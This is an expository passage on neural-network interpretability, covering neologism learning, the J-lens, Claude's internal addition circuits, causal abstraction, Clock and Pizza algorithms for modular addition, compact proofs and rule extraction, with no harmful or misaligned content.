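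Bazzani and Mossing's training results support the distinction between reconstruction and truth. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the verbalisers got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen might have used for maths problems. When Bazzani and Mossing briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training, the claims that could be checked against the input became considerably more accurate. Using the same reward throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges. Claims about a model's beliefs can't be rewarded this way unless someone already knows what the model believes.

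### A new word and its definition

Neologism learning starts from examples of a behaviour instead of an activation. John Hewitt, who had earlier helped to devise the control tasks for probes, introduced it with Robert Geirhos and Been Kim in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord, Geirhos and Kim developed it further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes the following steps:

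1. The researchers collect answers that share a property, such as being very short. They end each prompt with "Give me a … answer" and put a new word in the gap.
2. They leave all the model's weights unchanged and train only the new word's embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the collected answers.
3. They ask the model for synonyms or a description of the new word, which they call self-verbalisation.
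4. They put the synonym or description in the new word's place and check whether the model behaves in the same way. This is plug-in evaluation.

The second step looks for the vector e that makes the sum

Σ log P(answer | prompt, e)

as large as possible over all the examples. The model can't store the behaviour anywhere else, because only the few thousand numbers in e can change.

In an early experiment, the collected answers were terse single sentences. The researchers asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms of the new word, expecting words like "short" or "concise". It included "lack", which they first took for a failure. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe and added "Give me a lack answer". After a short introduction, Gemma wrote "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a much shorter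 recipe than usual when the prompt included "lack", so the effect isn't limited to Gemma, though Google developed both models. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

"Lack" therefore passes plug-in evaluation, but it would mislead people as a definition, because they would hardly expect "a lack answer" to be a brief one. Plug-in evaluation, like the reconstruction error, measures how words affect a model. To test whether a definition also works for people, researchers could check whether people can use it to sort new answers as the new word does.

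Hewitt and colleagues claim that people and models need new words to discuss the concepts that machines learn, because existing human languages aren't enough. The experiments give this only weak support. The first ones used new words for the length and variety of answers, and later ones included words for incorrect answers and flattery. People already have words for all of these. "Terse" describes the tiramisu recipe better than "single-sentence" does, so the researchers' first description may have been a poor choice. "Lack" is also an English word, though Gemma responds to it in an unexpected way.

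Longer definitions also use ordinary English, with mixed success. Gemma described the word for incorrect answers as indicating a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, which is roughly right. Another description mentioned truncated sentences and random characters, which doesn't fit an answer that is fluent but false.

To support the stronger claim, researchers would need a new word whose effect they could not reproduce with any English description, even after a serious search. The trained embedding would still be useful only to the model. People would have to learn the word from examples, as the grandmasters tried to learn AlphaZero's concepts, but they could at least use the word to ask the model about its meaning.

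### The part that is ready for words

Both methods ask a model to write a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead calculated which words an activation makes a model more disposed to say. Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here, the inputs are a token's activations h_ℓ at layer ℓ, and the outputs are the final-layer activations h_final at the same token and all later ones. Averaging these tables over positions and 1,000 texts gives

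J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores produces one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects that occur only in particular contexts. For example, if a change raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is 0. A direction with a large average effect on a word's score represents a general disposition to say that word, now or later.

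Typically, about 25 J-lens directions are noticeably active at any one point. The J-space consists of all the activations formed by adding positive amounts of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this verbalisable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

That small part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. To give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a model first has to identify the animal. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked in 70% of 50 similar questions.

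The J-lens picks out verbalisable directions by design, so they can be expected to affect what the model says. To test whether they are also special for reasoning, the researchers found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, although this part usually held only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the J-space. This is good evidence that the model uses the verbalisable part for such questions.

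Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace described in a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. The neuronal version, which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop, predicts a sudden commitment to one interpretation of an ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they mixed the embeddings of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later ones switched sharply from one country to the other. But the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers in one direction. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models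 have experiences.

### Grammar without the workspace

To test which of Sonnet 4.5's abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. It became much worse at two-step questions, translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, falling well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep in its activations.

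Grammar was among the abilities the model kept after the directions were removed. Its score hardly changed on CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concerned syntax and other low-level matters. The model's use of grammar without the J-space resembles Ryle's knowing how.

A word's category can enter the J-space when a task requires it. In one experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It answered "unacceptable" when asked to predict the word, and the J-lens showed no word for adjectives. When asked for the word's part of speech instead, it answered "adjective", and that label appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the same passage. So the model can choose an adjective without the label in its J-space. But it may have relied on narrower properties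 instead of a general category, as with BERT and nouns.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic, but they partly define "automatic" by this survival. A better test of their idea uses the same information for different tasks. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the pattern was very consistent. It suggests that the model also represents the language outside the J-space and uses that representation to write.

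The 10% figure probably understates how much a model can put into words, because the J-lens covers only single tokens and so misses many concepts that take several. The figure also doesn't limit what people or other tools can describe. A researcher can train a probe for plural nouns whether or not the model is ready to produce the word "plural". A list of active words isn't an explanation either, since the word "spider" alone doesn't show what the model will do with it.

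### How Claude adds and how it explains addition

A method can name the steps of a computation without explaining how the model carries them out. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A person would write down the same results, but they don't show how the model got 21 from 4 and 17.

Lindsey and colleagues, who had traced the question about the state containing Dallas, also looked inside a single addition in their 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two main paths that ran in parallel:

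- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with one near 60 to get a sum of about 92.
- The other found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5.

Together, the two results give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

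This explains correctly how to add, but it doesn't describe the method Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model. Claude probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add separately, through training that depended only on whether its answers were right. A network's explanation can therefore be useful to a pupil and still be poor evidence of how the network itself works.

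The researchers traced the paths in a substitute network that imitates Claude and is easier to read, so, as Šekrst and Geld point out, their explanation holds for Claude only as far as the substitute is faithful. A natural language autoencoder might not do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its texts describe what an activation encodes at one point and can't reveal the algorithm that a model follows. Still, ordinary language can describe Claude's way of adding, which combines an estimate of the answer's size with a rule for the last digit. Anyone can understand this method and use it to add other numbers.

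## Can a symbolic account replace the network?

Ordinary language can describe how Claude adds, but the description isn't enough to reproduce Claude's arithmetic, because it leaves out how Claude arrives at each estimate and when the estimates go wrong. An account meant to replace a network can succeed to three degrees. The first is to give the same outputs, the second is to also go through the same intermediate steps, and the third is to do both briefly enough for a person to follow. A list of every input with its output reaches only the first. A copy of the weights reaches the second, but nobody can follow it. The rule for XOR is short, but it gives the same outputs as two networks that take different steps, so it doesn't describe the steps of either.

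### Testing whether the steps match

Running the network is enough to compare its outputs with those of a symbolic account, but researchers use causal abstraction to compare the steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines causal abstraction formally. One of the paper's tasks presents four items, and the answer is yes if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The answer is therefore yes for AABB and ABCD, and no for AABC. One possible algorithm works out L (whether the first two match) and R (whether the last two match), and answers yes if L and R are the same.

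An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map links the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable affects the output in the same way as the corresponding change to the network. The usual test is a swap:

1. Run the algorithm on AABB. L and R are both true, so it answers yes.
2. Run it on ABCC, where L is false, and copy this value of L into the first run. L and R now differ, so the answer becomes no.
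3. Patch the network in the same way, copying whatever part of the activations supposedly carries L. The network should now answer no.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The strict definition covers every possible change to the variables, but in practice researchers test only values that real inputs produce.

L seldom corresponds to its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to L and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, L corresponds to one or more directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

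### Adding on a circle

Researchers have probably explained networks trained on modular addition more thoroughly than any others. In modular addition, only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

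Its method is easier to follow with a modulus of 5, where 3 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2. To add a and b, the network scores each candidate answer c as cos(2π(a + b − c)/5), which is highest when a + b − c is a multiple of 5. The table also shows a second wave with twice the frequency.

| Candidate c | cos(2π(7 − c)/5) | cos(4π(7 − c)/5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
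| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One wave is enough to pick out 2 here. With a modulus of 113, however, a wave of the lowest frequency would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network therefore adds up waves of five frequencies, which all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

To compute the scores, the network first places each number on a circle. With a modulus of 5, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 is at (0.31, −0.95). It then combines the two positions by the school formulas for the sum of two angles, where w is the frequency:

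cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 3 and 4, this gives (−0.81, 0.59), which is the position of 2. The last matrix compares this point with the position of every candidate:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which splits a series of numbers into waves, showed that the embeddings consisted almost entirely of six frequencies, five of which mattered in later parts of the network. The matrix that turns the ordinary units' activations into scores had only ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the angle-sum formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.

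When they then removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network performed much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced its loss by 70%. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 4.7·10⁻⁸.

The formula therefore adds slightly better than the network it describes, but the missing 5% makes it an inexact account of how confident the network is about a particular sum. In that respect it is an approximation of the kind Smolensky had in mind. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the ordinary units supply the products in the formulas but, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they did not show how units that can only add and cut off negative values multiply. The 2024 paper proposes that the units perform a numerical integration,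 in which each unit contributes one strip of the area under a curve.

### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm in very similar networks, this time with a modulus of 59. They call the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Networks learned the Pizza when their attention was fixed in advance, so that they couldn't use it to multiply.

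The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it simply averages the two positions. With a modulus of 5, the average of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77). The averages for 0 and 2 and for 1 and 1 lie on the same straight line through the centre, and these pairs also have the sum 2. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the average is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The score is

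|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and is close to 0 when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles answered every question correctly.

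For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, 75% might have seemed a reasonable fit to a somewhat messy network. A fairly high figure for variance explained is therefore weak evidence that an account has the right steps. Finding the circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, isn't enough either, because both algorithms use it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the Clock then multiplies parts of the two positions, while the Pizza only adds them.

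Whether these are two algorithms depends on how much detail the account includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from several remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the answer, and only one candidate fits them all. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' result, because the networks may combine frequencies in the same way and still process each one differently.

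Accounts of related tasks have needed revision too. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations, such as performing two rearrangements of a set in sequence, using matrices instead of rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same kind of task and described a different algorithm, based on sorting the rearrangements into families. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every modular operation has a known formula to look for, so other cases may be harder still.

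### Proofs that measure an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a stricter way to measure how much an account explains. It turns the account into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy, but this takes a long time. A good account should allow a much shorter proof of nearly the same figure.

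They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so when the numbers are 60, 59, 20 and 3, the 60 gets about 77% of the attention. The table gives the average results for three of their 102 proof strategies.

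| What the proof uses | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division of the network into separate pathways | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs needs about 67 million times fewer operations than checking every input, but the accuracy it guarantees is almost 30 points below the networks' actual 99.9%. The guarantee is lower because the proof assumes the worst about everything the account doesn't explain, so a poor account weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. With equally short proofs, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks that fitted their simplified description of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, regardless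 of how researchers found the explanation.

A proof that assumes the worst about every small error can greatly overestimate the total. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of plus or minus 0.1. If the signs are random, the total error is typically about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues found that small errors added up in this way and ruined some of their proofs, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, networks may work partly for reasons that nobody can state briefly, even when the main mechanism is simple.

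The method has already exposed gaps in one of the accounts above. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues combined and extended the two explanations of networks that compose rearrangements. Their new explanation yielded useful guarantees for many of their networks, but they reported that the earlier explanations alone yielded none.

### When any algorithm fits

A compact proof pays for whatever an account leaves out. Causal abstraction has a cost that nobody counts, because the alignment map φ can do some of the computing. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must lead to different activations in every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The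 network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order. The idea of the argument is as follows:

1. Because each input has its own activations, φ can recognise the input from them.
2. It can therefore give each input a separate code, both in the coordinates assigned to a variable such as L and in the remaining ones.
3. A swap between two runs puts together codes that never occur together normally. The definition doesn't restrict what φ⁻¹ does with such a combination.
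4. So φ⁻¹ can convert each combination into activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

Every swap then succeeds, but only because φ works like a table of answers.

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily this happens. Language models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm fitted Pythia models perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the fit was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved as the model got better at the task.

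One remedy is to allow only linear maps. This works if the network encodes the variables linearly, but a test that relies on this assumption can't show that it is true. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis on this evidence but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

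Another remedy is to report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. This has the same difficulty as choosing a probe, since no principle determines how much complexity is too much. A third is to test the map on new kinds of cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed, as a table of answers would. Testing on new cases is probably the best of the three remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network encodes information. It is also easy to repeat the search on a network with random weights, and a map that fits such a network just as well is no evidence about the trained one.

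The theorem doesn't refute the Clock or the Pizza, because both specify where each quantity is and use simple maps to read it. But it means that the map is part of the explanation, so the length of an account includes both the algorithm and the map. Researchers who translate networks into logic have the same problem. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) that without a principled encoding, every network represents all possible logical knowledge.

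### Extracting rules and trees

Researchers tried to extract rules from networks long before causal abstraction. This is possible in principle. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list classes of networks that have exact equivalents in some form of logic. Transformers, for instance, correspond to first-order logic with an added way of expressing majorities. In these cases a network and its logical equivalent differ only in form, but the logical statements may be just as hard to read as the weights.

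A common compromise is the M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N conditions hold. Take a unit that is on when

3·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 + x4

is at least 4, where each input is 0 or 1. The rule "at least two of the four inputs are on" agrees with the unit in 14 of the 16 possible cases. It fails when only x2 and x4 are on and when only x3 and x4 are on. The exact rule is "x1 and at least one other, or both x2 and x3". One more clause removes the last errors here, but a unit with hundreds of unequal weights may need an enormous number of exceptions.

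Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, searched for the best M-of-N rules for each layer of several networks, with a penalty for long rules. Generally, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Errors also build up when the rules for one layer feed into those for the next. If the rules for each of ten layers were right 95% of the time and any error made the final answer wrong, the whole set would be right only about 60% of the time. Odense therefore suggests using rules for the last layer alone, which would replace only the last step of the computation with a readable account. That layer's inputs would be explained by other means, such as pictures that show which parts of an image affect them.

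A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can reproduce the network's function exactly. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, trace the activations for each input through the layers, turn them into a path and join the paths into one tree. An exact tree may be very large, however. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network computes a single weighted sum. A tree could test each unit in turn and give the right sum at the end of each branch, but 50 units have about 10¹⁵ combinations of on and off, and the tree might need a branch for each.

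Symbolic regression, which Vafa and colleagues used on their orbit model, also has to balance a formula's length against its accuracy. A short formula can summarise a network only if the network's behaviour is close to a function that can be written briefly.

### Simpler networks and larger models

Researchers can train a simpler network instead of looking for a simpler account of an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which researchers can trace by hand. For a set of simple tasks, the team removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed well. The parts that remained were about 16 times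 smaller than those left in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In the sparse model, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. This account gives the right outputs, describes the steps the model takes, and fits into two sentences. But it covers only one small skill of one small model. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. An account of a sparse model also doesn't explain the models that people already use.

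Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used to trace Claude's addition, do apply to such models. A graph shows which features affected one another as the model produced one particular output. The researchers draw it from their substitute network, which replaces the model's blocks of ordinary units. In a companion paper, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues report that the best substitute for an 18-layer model, run without corrections, predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. For each graph, the researchers therefore add the difference between substitute and original as error nodes, which restore the original output but have no interpretation. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

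Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. A quarter is low for an account meant to replace the network. Each graph also explains the model's behavior on only one prompt, whereas the Clock formula covers all 12,769 sums.

### The argument that there is no short description

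Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that there may be no short account of what a network has learned. They contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to explain in books how to play Go well, with little success, because any small set of rules for good play leaves out others that still make a large difference.

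Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any network with broad abilities. Most of the information in its weights comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particulars that don't follow from anything simpler. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that one in a famous song is red. A short description would have to leave out most such facts, and would then perform badly. But the code that defines and trains a network is fewer than 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that we best understand a network through its architecture, its training objective and its learning rule. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

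The Go and balloon examples support different conclusions. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that searched every possible game would play perfectly, so perfect play has a short description, but one that takes impossibly long to run. AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself, so its knowledge of the game doesn't consist of particulars about the world. Go seems to lack a short description that anyone could use quickly. There are too many facts about balloons for a short description, but each is easy to understand. An encyclopedia is also hard to compress, but people can read it an article at a time. If a network's parts can be separated, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' small language model, a very long account could still be useful to someone who needs only a few pages of it.

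Training can also make a network simpler. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, grokking usually comes with a fall in the network's complexity, as a general method replaces memorised examples. This can fit Lillicrap and Kording's view, because there is a simple rule for modular addition but not for recognising balloons.

Their advice to study training has had some success. Nanda and colleagues found that their network didn't grok without a pressure towards small weights or some similar constraint. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising, which explains why training eventually favours it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why a network settles on certain frequencies, comparing the process to a lottery among the random starting weights. But researchers could ask these questions only after they had looked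 inside a trained network and found the frequencies. Knowing the training code is also not enough to predict which algorithm a network will learn, since small changes in the settings or starting weights can determine whether it learns the Clock or the Pizza.

### What a partial account can establish

Lillicrap and Kording accept that an incomplete model of the brain may be good enough for a practical purpose, such as predicting eye movements. This matters more for artificial networks, because people seldom want an explanation to replace a whole network. They usually have a narrower question, which an account may answer exactly even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the network.

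Odense describes a system that predicted which hospital patients would survive. It approved a group for discharge although they had an especially deadly combination of symptoms. Such patients had survived in the past because hospitals treated them as emergencies, but the system had no information about the treatment. A doctor who learns that the system approves patients with these symptoms for discharge knows that it mustn't decide about them, and doesn't need to know how it handles any others.

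It is harder to show that a system has no such faults than to find one, because even a hundred good rules don't prove that the rest are good. An account would have to put a limit on what the unexplained parts can do. Compact proofs do this, and their guarantee of 70.2% holds for every part of those networks, including the parts that Gross and colleagues didn't understand. So far, researchers have such guarantees only for very small networks on artificial tasks, and they are hard to extend because worst-case errors build up. For large language models, partial accounts can currently reveal faults and correct some of them, but they can't rule out others.
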